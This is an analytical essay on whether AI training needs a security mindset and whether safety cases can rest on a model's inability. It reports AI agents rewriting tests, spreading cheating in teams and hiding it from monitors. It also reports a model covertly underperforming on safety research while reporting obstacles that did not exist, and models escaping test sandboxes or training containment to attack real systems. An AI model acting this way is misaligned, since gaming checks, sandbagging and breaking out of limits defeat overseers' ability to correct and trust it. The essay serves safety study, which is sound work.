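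Finally, chess players can learn from defeat, but a contest with a superintelligence might not allow a second attempt. Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day against Leela, and the project had played over a million odds games by December 2025, so its members could measure what each piece was worth.

Developers could partly make up for this by practising on a frozen copy of the AI, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. The AI could not practise on copies of its developers, although it could practise on other people if it was allowed to talk to them. The developers' advantage would shrink if the AI kept learning after the copy was made, and it would disappear if even the copy was too dangerous to run.

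## Is a trained AI an adversary in the sense that security has in mind?

Leela tries to beat its human opponents because its developers trained it to win. But most developers train AI systems to be useful, so a defender may not be facing an opponent. The alignment researcher Quintin Pope made this objection in 2023, after Yudkowsky argued in a podcast interview that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope put the risk at about 5 per cent and thought the security mindset was the wrong approach to training AI.

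### Pope's objection

Pope's main point is that training involves no attacker. Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, making many small changes to the network's internal numbers that each slightly improve its score. If a security measure blocks 99 per cent of new attacks, attackers learn which ones get through and use only those, so the measure soon blocks almost nothing. But if a training method gives an AI good values 99 per cent of the time, nothing in gradient descent searches for a way around the method, so the figure stays at 99 per cent, which Pope considers very close to a full solution.

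He also argues that most human activities are unlike computer security, and he thinks people would find the security mindset less strange if it were useful in many of those activities. Parents, for example, do not raise their children by trying to prove that the children will have exactly the intended goals.

Neural networks also tolerate changes that would ruin ordinary software. Developers can swap neighbouring layers (successive stages of the network's calculation) or double the network's size, and it will usually still work. In contrast, a rocket would explode if its builders doubled its fuel tanks at random, and a password's salt would be nearly useless if a programmer added it after hashing rather than before. Pope concludes that machine learning is a strange field of its own and that people should be wary of importing intuitions from other fields.

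Pope accepts that an AI in public use has adversaries, because some users write prompts designed to make a chatbot break its maker's rules. But the chatbot does not look for such prompts. Anyone, however moral, would behave badly under enough pain or exhaustion, and Pope does not think this makes everyone untrustworthy. For him, trust depends on whether a person or an AI tries to avoid the conditions that would corrupt them.

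Pope concedes that an AI that already had harmful goals would be an adversary, and that the security mindset would then be appropriate. He doubts that anyone could build a system to withstand every hostile intelligence, so he wants developers to avoid creating a hostile AI. Yudkowsky wants the same thing, as Pope acknowledges, but thinks it is much harder than Pope does.

### One kilobyte of input

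Yudkowsky had partly answered the objection in a 2017 MIRI dialogue. A character named Amber suggests that security is difficult because the programmer faces an adversary who may be cleverer. Another, Coral, replies that the adversary matters less than the optimisation pressure.

Her example is a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, which she rounds to 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. The chance that a random input is a bad one is

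10¹⁰⁰ / 10²⁴⁰⁰ = 10⁻²³⁰⁰.

A computer that received a billion random inputs a second would process about 4 × 10²⁶ in the age of the universe. The chance that even one was bad would be about 4 × 10⁻²²⁷⁴, so ordinary use would almost certainly never reveal the fault.

A search could find a bad input almost at once. Suppose the program misbehaves whenever 958 of the 1,000 bytes have particular values, whatever the other 42 are. That gives about 10¹⁰¹ bad inputs, roughly Coral's figure. If each correct byte makes a small measurable difference, as in the timing attack on the fortress, a search can find the correct bytes one at a time. It needs at most 958 × 256 = 245,248 attempts, which take a quarter of a millisecond at a billion a second.

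The search needs no ill will or understanding of the program, just as the process that bred a radio from transistors needed no understanding of radio. But it needs feedback on partial progress. If the program behaves identically until all 958 bytes are right, the search does no better than chance. Coral's calculation therefore shows that training could reach states that random tests would never reveal. Whether training reaches them depends on whether the steps towards them raise the score.

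### Cats and guacamole

Later work largely supports what Pope wrote about swapping layers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted and swapped neighbouring layers in language models. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. The early and final layers were more fragile than the middle ones.

However, networks cope much worse with changes chosen to do the most damage, which Lad and colleagues were not searching for. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini showed a photograph of a tabby cat that an image classifier had correctly identified with 88 per cent confidence. After an attacker altered the pixels too slightly for people to notice, the same classifier was 99 per cent confident that the picture showed guacamole.

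The attacker finds such alterations by gradient descent, the method developers use to train the network, but adjusts the picture to increase the network's errors instead of adjusting the network to reduce them. Random noise of the same size would hardly ever have this effect, for the same reason that it hardly ever fools Alice's checksum.

Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to prevent these attacks. In 2018 Carlini and two colleagues examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on making it hard for an attacker to work out which way to change the input, and the team broke six of those completely and one partly. In 2020 Carlini and another group got past all 13 newer defences they tried.

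Carlini's talk, from about 2024, described a defence that had appeared that year at a top security conference. The classifier labelled 92 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly, and its accuracy rose to 100 per cent under its designers' own attack. An attack that improves accuracy is probably going in the wrong direction, so Carlini reversed it by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5 per cent. By then researchers had written around 9,000 papers on the problem, and the best defences had barely improved in four years.

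Language models have a similar record. All 22 models in a 2025 contest broke their own rules under attack, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. The research group FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that by July 2026 the cost of reliably getting past safeguards varied more than a hundredfold between four leading models.

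Carlini thinks it is useful to imagine an attacker even where there isn't one, in order to estimate the worst case. If somebody who is trying to make a model deceive its users cannot do it, it will not happen by chance either. But an attacker's success does not show that the same failure is likely to happen by chance. An attacker can alter a photo of a cat so that a model labels it guacamole, but a camera is unlikely to take such a picture by accident. Carlini also suggested that his field may have chosen too hard a problem, since the attacker could see the whole model and change any pixel. He advised alignment researchers to choose problems that do not require solving this one first, which is close to Pope's advice.

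### Training against a grader

The record of broken defences matters for training only if something in training exploits weaknesses as an attacker would, and in many cases something does. Developers have no formula for a good answer, so they often train a second network to predict which answers people will like, and use its ratings to train the first. The second network has blind spots, as the cat classifier did. Training pushes the first network towards answers the second rates highly, including bad ones that fall in its blind spots.

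FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) calls the second network a helper. It argues that the main system is more likely to exploit the helper if developers train the main system on the helper's ratings. The danger is smaller if the helper only inspects the main system, for example by looking inside it for unwanted goals, and developers train the main system on a score that hardly depends on what the helper finds.

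Pope's 99 per cent may not last in these conditions. Suppose a model tries 10,000 dishonest shortcuts during training, and a check catches 9,900 of them. Developers penalise those, so they become rarer, while the other 100 receive full reward and become more common. After enough rounds, most of the remaining shortcuts will be ones the check misses, as if attackers had adapted to it.

That outcome is not inevitable, because the shortcuts may disappear altogether if honest work scores as well and the model learns it first. Pope's contrast between attackers and gradient descent is also correct for a method that developers use once, which is the case he described, but it fails when they keep training against the same check.

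### Plans that fool their judge

In some designs, the finished AI does the searching itself. In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner criticised proposals in which one part of an AI, the actor, suggests plans and another part, the grader, rates them. If the actor's only aim is a high rating, it will look for plans that fool the grader, even if the intended goal is as simple as making diamonds.

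Suppose one plan in a million tricks the grader into giving it top marks. An actor that considers ten plans has about one chance in 100,000 of finding such a plan. An actor that considers ten million will almost certainly find one, and will prefer it to every honest plan with a lower rating. The design therefore works less well the more plans the actor considers. Turner doubted that anyone could build a grader with no such errors.

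He compared two children. One wants to work hard and behave well, and the other wants his mother to judge that he is doing so. They act alike while young. As the second child grows cleverer, he notices mistakes in his mother's judgment, such as a soft spot for the gym teacher, and spends more time near that teacher. If he became a superintelligence, he would look for whatever argument would make her judge him most favourably. The first child has no reason to look for such mistakes.

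Turner was criticising how a finished AI makes decisions, not the use of grades in training. He thought the problem was specific to these designs rather than to alignment in general. One contributor to the online discussion *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* draws a related distinction, arguing that a model that only predicts text needs protection from its users' inputs, while an AI that searches through plans also needs protection from its own search.

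Developers who follow Turner's advice still have to find out which child their model resembles. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that pursues what its grader rewards instead of what its designers intended. Training can also teach other wrong aims. In one well-known experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and the AI learned to run to the right.

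Pope thinks that training almost never gives a network the goal of maximising its score. He compares this to water, which flows downhill but does not dig out a lake bed to get lower. Likewise, a language model predicts text without having that as a goal, and does not try to make future text easier to predict.

### Useful or secure?

Ben Pace had earlier argued in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019) that the product itself might search for flaws. In most engineering, a slightly faulty product breaks or works badly, but Pace compared a faulty AI to a bridge that looks for its own weaknesses and hides them until it can bring down itself and every other bridge.

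For this reason he doubted that understanding AI systems a little better would make them safer. He imagined prison staff who get prisoners to do office work. If the staff start watching block 17, they can reward good work there and punish anyone who digs a tunnel. The prisoners then dig in block 18 instead. The staff get more useful work out of them but have not prevented an escape.

The prisoners in this example already want to escape, and Pope would dispute that an AI does. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied to Pace that developers can try to avoid creating a powerful adversary, and if they succeed, they never need security against it. He listed several ways this might happen. Developers might align a system slightly cleverer than people and use it to design the next one. People's abilities might grow along with AI's, so that no system is far ahead. Powerful AI systems might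 turn out to have no explicit goals, or people might agree not to build the most dangerous kinds.

Shah accepted that this would require some thinking like that of security engineers. If developers rely on a detector to catch a hostile AI before it becomes powerful, they need great confidence in the detector. But until the detector fails, no strong opponent is working against it. Developers therefore need a very low rate of accidental failure, which is easier to achieve than a defence against attack. This distinction no longer holds if they train the AI on the detector's output. Shah added that he would be far less optimistic if he expected AI to improve in a sudden jump.

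Another commenter, explaining MIRI's position, answered that Yudkowsky also wants to avoid creating an adversary, but thinks this is extremely difficult and does not want a safety plan to depend on its being easy. Shah agreed that a plan with fewer assumptions would be better, other things being equal. But he expected it to take much more time and effort, and whether developers have that time is a question of fact. He also hoped that AI systems would first fail in non-catastrophic ways, so that people could learn what to look for.

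### When would we want a weaker learner?

The online essay *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* argues that training needs a security mindset even if nobody involved is hostile. Developers rely on assumptions, such as that the training examples teach only good behaviour. A more capable learner does no harm if these assumptions are true, but if they are false, it is more likely to discover and act on whatever the developers overlooked, so a weaker one would be safer. According to the essay, the situation is then adversarial because the developers' safety depends on the learner failing to learn something.

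One of its examples is an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected populations of beetles for having few adults. Some populations became less fertile, as he might have hoped, and others developed more slowly, but some increasingly ate their own eggs and larvae. This happened without an adversary, because Wade's selection favored any trait that kept the number of adults low.

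In another example, the author runs a role-playing game and plans long, tragic battles. The players discover that, under the author's own rules, bread, garlic and a cheap healing potion make a bomb that kills every enemy. The players don't want to harm the author, but the plan works only if they don't find the recipe.

The essay's most relevant case is an AI that writes software. The AI's developers reward working code and penalise any security flaw they can find. If the AI once writes a flaw they cannot find, which a weaker programmer might never have done, they reward the code in full and so train the AI to write flaws of that kind.

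A commenter objected that false assumptions can cause harm even if nothing discovers that they are false, as in a badly designed nuclear reactor. An intelligent system might also notice a false assumption and do nothing about it, or tell its makers. This is a good objection, because the essay shows that ability can be dangerous when the developers are mistaken, but not that they are mistaken or that the AI will use their mistake against them. If an AI with good values found a flaw in its training, greater ability would make it more helpful.

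### Agents that cheat

When Pope wrote, developers trained language models mostly to predict text and added a little reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its actions. Since then they have used far more reinforcement learning, especially on tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the result. Models have learned to cheat on some of these tasks, which is called reward hacking.

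*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, described models that altered the tests or the scoring program, or found a stored copy of the answer. METR found that the models did this even though they showed they knew what their users wanted. Teaching a model what people want is therefore not enough to make it act accordingly.

By the end of 2026, several groups had measured how often models cheat. The security startup Gray Swan tested them in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reported the lowest rate, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported the highest. The Center for AI Safety published its own measure, CheatBench, which IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* described. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman,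 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts.

| Test | Lowest rate of cheating | Highest rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| CheatBench, October 2026 | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 78% (Grok) |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, May 2026 | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1) |

The tests use different tasks and definitions, so the figures are not comparable between rows. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, cheated in 4.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs but has a rate of 11 per cent on CheatBench. The differences within each row are large, though.

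Those differences seem to come partly from training. Thaman compared closely related models and found that those trained with more reinforcement learning cheated more. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also concluded that training methods, including alignment training, substantially shape cheating and that ability alone does not explain it, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Pope can cite the low rates as evidence that developers can train the habit out, though Yudkowsky can cite the high ones as evidence that doing so takes deliberate work.

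There is also evidence that reward hacking is not always easy to learn. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes small training runs in which models could exploit a flawed check. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for exploits. In one run, cheating increased about one-fifth as fast as the reward did. These runs were much smaller than those of the leading companies, so they are weak evidence about the largest models.

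If an agent cheated on 0.8 per cent of its opportunities to cheat, independently each time, it would have a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 of them. Gray Swan says that agents meet such opportunities many times a day and that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero.

Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments in which agents wrote programs that had to pass several tests, one of which was faulty. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent broke this rule, compared with 33 per cent of agents in teams in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work.

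Vaid traced the gap to a single sentence in the teams' instructions, which stated that code would be accepted if it passed the tests the agents could see. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Working with other agents increased cheating later. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheating had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

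The agents could behave this way without being hostile towards people. They responded to what seemed to earn acceptance, much as employees might. But a defender who had tested the agents one at a time would have badly underestimated how often a team of them would break the rule.

Two further findings are harder to explain as harmless corner-cutting. When researchers trained a model on coding tasks from a real production process, its scores for misaligned behaviour rose on all six of their tests at about the time it began to cheat regularly, so the bad behaviour had spread beyond the tasks that rewarded it. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model with internet access attacked a real software project outside the test. The testers had switched off its safeguards against hacking. AISI reported no resulting harm. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the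 target was a real, unrelated person, the model did not attack less often.

Asking models about their conduct does not settle what they intended, because a model that lies about a shortcut can give the same answer as one that sincerely thinks it was allowed. In other tests, which counted any forbidden shortcut or step outside the task as cheating, AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 9.1 to 14.1 per cent for four of the models, over 475 runs each.

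Mantas Mazeika, who helped create CheatBench, told IT Brew that developers may be accidentally training models to hide their cheating, because evading the monitor is the most efficient way to earn the reward. A 99 per cent check loses its value in this way. Mazeika said the problem had been mainly theoretical until recently.

### Words and facts

Some of the disagreement is about what "security mindset" means. Pope treats it as a claim that intuitions from computer security predict what will work in AI. One reader replied that Schneier's account of it begins with an ant farm and concerns how anything can fail. In Schneier's sense, a developer who asks whether a model could earn its reward dishonestly is already using the security mindset. Pope supports that work, and wrote that how to build an AI that does not game its specifications is the question alignment researchers should be studying.

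Pope is right that gradient descent is not an adversary in the usual sense, because it is not an agent and does not try to defeat anyone. Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on it being one, since a search without intent can find the same flaws an adversary would. A trained agent that rewrites its own tests does fit the definition, at least during the task, but it is an adversary of the test and need not be an adversary of people in general.

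They also disagree about how often training produces an AI that works against its makers. In a debate with another reader, Pope wrote that researchers had already made enormous progress on the problem, mostly by using large pretrained models, which are better at generalising correctly from limited guidance. The reader replied that most combinations of training data and score would still produce an AI with the wrong aims, so choosing a good one requires a security mindset.

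The cheating rates of 2026 are only partial evidence for choosing between them. Developers can evidently reduce cheating a great deal, and several have not done so. But a rate of 0.8 per cent includes only the cheating that testers noticed. A model with that rate may have learned to be honest, or it may have learned which kinds of cheating get caught. Researchers could test which is true by giving the model opportunities to cheat when it has no reason to think anyone is watching, though these are harder to fake for a more capable model.

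## Can developers argue that present models are safe because of what they cannot do?

Developers who cannot tell whether a model is honest may still show that it is too weak to do serious harm. Nobody needed to study the motives of GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019, because it could barely keep to one subject for a page. Developers can make the same case for a more capable model with an inability argument, which shows that the model fails at tasks it would have to perform to cause the harm. The argument uses test results to claim that something is impossible, so its strength depends on how far failing a test is evidence that a model lacks an ability.

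### From a harm to a test

Engineers in other fields have made such arguments for decades. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers keep revising it until the system goes out of service.

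Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, applied the practice to AI and set out the inability argument in detail. Its steps are roughly these:

1. A red team, whose job is to play the attacker, names the harms to avoid and the strategies by which the model or its users could bring them about.
2. For each strategy, the red team designs proxy tasks. These are safer tasks that any model capable of the strategy should also be able to do.
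3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after developers have trained it on examples of people doing them.
4. That training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will go on failing while it is in use, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the model and its users are.

An AI might build up destructive power without human help by, for example, earning money on the internet, copying itself onto more computers and saving the profits. Clymer and colleagues suggest a simple proxy test of whether a model can use a web browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. A model that can't do this is unlikely to support itself online.

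The developer has to show that every strategy for causing the harm requires at least one ability that the model lacks. One missing ability is enough to rule out a strategy, so testers can ignore the other abilities that strategy requires. But it does not rule out strategies that don't require that ability. For example, a model that cannot open an account might persuade a person to open one.

Clymer and colleagues also ask for a margin of safety. Testers set easier versions of each task. The margin is how much harder a real attack is than the hardest version the model can complete, and for GPT-2 it was very large.

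*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out the argument for cyberattacks. It defines each danger by its attacker, method and target. In the main example, a technical person with no security training uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. The harm counts as out of reach if this person, with the model's help, still performs worse than a cybersecurity apprentice. Testers begin with the easiest ways of doing damage, because a model that cannot help with those probably cannot help with harder ones. This assumes that the same things are difficult for the model as for people.

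In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind applied the argument to deliberate misuse. They see no need for special safeguards if a model scores below set thresholds on tests of dangerous abilities. In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial version of a wider risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report rated the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible".

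### What 300 failures establish

Suppose that testers run 300 trials and the model fails every one. Its success rate may still be above zero. If it succeeds with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it fails all of them is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If a model fails all 300 trials, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its success rate is below about 1 per cent, because a model with a higher rate would fail every trial less than one time in 20. As a rule of thumb, n failures in a row put the rate below about 3/n at the same level of confidence.

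One per cent is a high success rate if an attacker can make many attempts. At that rate, a model has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average has a 74 per cent chance of failing all 300 trials, but an attacker who runs it 5,000 times will almost certainly succeed. To bring the upper bound on the success rate down to one in a million, testers would need to see about three million failures in a row.

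The trials are also seldom independent. If the 300 trials are 30 tasks attempted ten times each, and the model always succeeds or always fails at a given task, they provide about as much evidence as 30 independent trials. The bound rises to 9.5 per cent.

The calculation also does not cover tasks unlike those in the test, or attempts with more effort behind them. Claude Mythos Preview needed days of encouragement to improve on the known attacks on AES, so 300 short runs might all have failed.

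A margin of safety helps more than extra trials do. If a model fails 300 difficult tasks and also fails much easier ones, its success rate on the difficult tasks is probably far below 1 per cent. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats the trials as coin tosses and ignores how close the model came to succeeding.

### Harms that nobody listed

Testers can only test for dangers they have thought of. Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, and accept that developers may not be able to foresee the novel ones. They propose that developers watch for novel attacks after release and be ready to take the model offline. They say this would not work if the damage came faster than anyone could respond, if the developer were reluctant to withdraw a profitable product, or if the model were open source, since other people would already have copies. They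 call the completeness of the analysis perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

An argument that a model is safe because of what it cannot do may leave out an ordinary possibility. In early 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up this research before fully automating it. A model that fails every test of full automation might therefore still create some of the danger.

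OpenAI had a similar experience with a model trained to work for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by OpenAI's own staff revealed new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from what it had learned, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. OpenAI sees this as support for gradual release, and it is, for failures that a company can survive. But the new tests cover failures that had already occurred, much like the lists of known viruses that Ranum ridiculed.

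Clymer and colleagues have a better reply, which is that the red team only has to be about as good at finding strategies as the people or AI systems that might use them. The developer can also test how well the model plans, since a poor planner is unlikely to invent a strategy that experts missed. This argument is reasonable for a model that clearly plans worse than its testers.

### Tests that miss what a model can do

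A model may also fail a test that it could have passed, because it had poor instructions, too little time or no access to a tool that an attacker would give it. Testers call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation". Goemans and colleagues recommend trying new instructions, adding software tools and training the model on examples until further effort brings little improvement.

Training on examples is the strongest of these methods, according to Clymer and colleagues, but it can fail if the model's best way of doing the task differs from the one in the examples. An attacker may also have better training material. A government, for instance, might have a secret collection of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues address this by setting the danger threshold low enough that a later improvement of this sort would not matter. Shah and colleagues similarly give their red teams advantages,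 such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may work much harder than a red team does.

Even a leading company can fail to elicit a model's full capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could time rare harmful actions well enough to avoid detection. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the company acknowledged it had "under-elicited" the model badly enough to undermine its confidence in the result, and that it had no other test to use instead.

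Thorough elicitation is also dangerous, because testers remove a model's safeguards and give it tools to find out the most it can do. AISI did this before a model attacked a real software project. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a secure test and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Testing for a harm is safe only if the model cannot cause it, and the test is meant to find out whether it can.

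### Models that hold back

In 2024 Goemans and colleagues treated deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, as hypothetical and thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Anthropic took the possibility more seriously in its August 2026 risk report. According to Kumari's summary in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A model that recognises a test might lower its score because somebody told it to, or to improve its chances of release.

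The best-documented case of underperformance involves a different motive. In August 2026, some OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was strangely bad at helping with safety work. It abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project stalled for days until the researcher switched to another model.

OpenAI investigated this in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). The researchers made pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, changing only the names, comments and documentation, so that one task looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 16 per cent of the graded items in the capability version and about 10 per cent in the safety version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored essentially the same on both.

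Open refusals explain little of this gap. It was still 5 percentage points after the researchers removed them, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an account by the Chinese technology site IT之家. It was 4.7 points after they also removed every run in which the model's written reasoning stated an intention to hold back secretly. It shrank to 0.75 points only when they removed all runs with even a passing ethical doubt.

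OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities in order to influence decisions about its release. In a comment that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Marcus Williams offered the simpler explanation that the model finds safety research tasks "sketchy" but does not want to refuse openly. Telling Astra to be careful widened the performance gap by half, which fits this explanation.

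Astra did much worse on work it was able to do, and whatever the motive, this weakens the argument that a model is safe because of what it cannot do. Tests of dangerous abilities are probably at least as likely as safety research to make a model cautious. An overcautious model's scores might therefore be most misleading on these tests.

Developers can check for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in several ways. They can train the model on successful examples, and a model that was holding back would then have to resist the training as well. They can also read the model's reasoning. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had an AI model search a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous abilities for sandbagging and refusals. This method works only if the reasoning at least occasionally reveals a decision to hold back. In most of the sessions in which OpenAI's staff first noticed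 the problem, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the company's monitors did not flag it.

A third option is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a test that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Yet OpenAI found that models that behaved better in its tests tended to behave better in actual use, so the tests still helped compare models. An inability argument needs more than a comparison, because even the weakest model may be capable enough to do harm.

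Success in a test is therefore stronger evidence about a model's ability than failure. A model that breaks into a system during a test has shown that it can do so, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. When a model fails, testers have to rule out bad instructions, lack of effort and reluctance before concluding that it lacked the ability.

### How long a result lasts

Even a perfect test describes only one model at one time. Anthropic's argument in the 2025 pilot also covered later models, but only within a stated scope, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its risk rating for catastrophic misalignment from "very low" to "low". It kept the rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, according to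 ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Once every new model passes a test, the test can no longer show that any of them lacks the ability it measures.

The proxy task from 2024, opening an account in a web browser, is also outdated. By September 2026 OpenAI was advertising Astra as a model that could search for jobs and apartments, so the task would be unlikely to stop it.

Results may also be going out of date faster than before. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent 11 weeks at the company with access to internal data. They concluded that its models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, they were improving 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic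 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty.

If a model had a safety margin that would have lasted 12 months at the old rate of progress, its successors would use it up in about six months at 1.9 times that rate, and in a little over four at 2.8 times. Outside review takes a large share of that time. METR's verdict on the automated-research risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July came out almost four months later, on 5 November. At 1.9 times the old rate, that delay equals about seven months of earlier progress.

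There are reasons to doubt the estimate. METR acknowledged that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, that it may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much", and mentions critics who question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. But a developer who relies on a margin has to plan for the high end of the range as well as the middle.

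Tests of released models may also be poor evidence about unreleased ones. METR's figure was higher than Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7 partly because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September 2026 an internal research model that OpenAI had designed to work offline used a weakness in DNS, the internet's address system, to get onto the internet during training and reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, testing and tool use with its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions.

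We can't tell from one incident how often incidents like it happen, and the monitoring did detect this one. But it happened while the model was still in training, before any release testing. If a company has trouble containing a model at that stage, a reassuring result for an older model is poor evidence about the risk the company is taking now.

### A conclusion that the reviewers could not fully check

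Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk had been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and to its training of the models to behave well, and they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk.

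That last admission matters a great deal, as some invented numbers can show. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20 per cent suspicion that the risk is high. If the risk is low, the review says so 95 per cent of the time. If the risk is high, a good review would wrongly call it low only 10 per cent of the time, and after a reassuring result the suspicion should fall to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 2.6 per cent.

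A poor review might rate a high risk as low 70 per cent of the time. The suspicion would then fall only to about 16 per cent, so the reader would have learned very little from the review.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low in that area too. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An inability argument is most useful if it fails visibly, with a model crossing a threshold well before it becomes dangerous. The threshold gives less warning if no one can be sure whether a model has crossed it.

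Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. She also argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk, even for a period of months.

### Testers who are weaker than the model

The people who developed the inability argument did not expect it to last. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on it and that later ones would need other arguments, because models would eventually acquire dangerous abilities. Clymer and colleagues rated the argument's suitability for very powerful AI as "weak", reasoning that a system able to automate half of all mental work could probably also support and copy itself on the internet.

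For some harms, developers can no longer make this argument. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "critical" level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, the model could find new flaws and work out how to attack secure systems without human help, according to Mint. The company's safety document, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, puts GPT-6.2 Astra at the same level for cybersecurity and at the lower "high" level for biology and AI self-improvement. OpenAI therefore can no longer argue that its best public model is too weak to carry out a serious cyberattack, and has to rely on safeguards.

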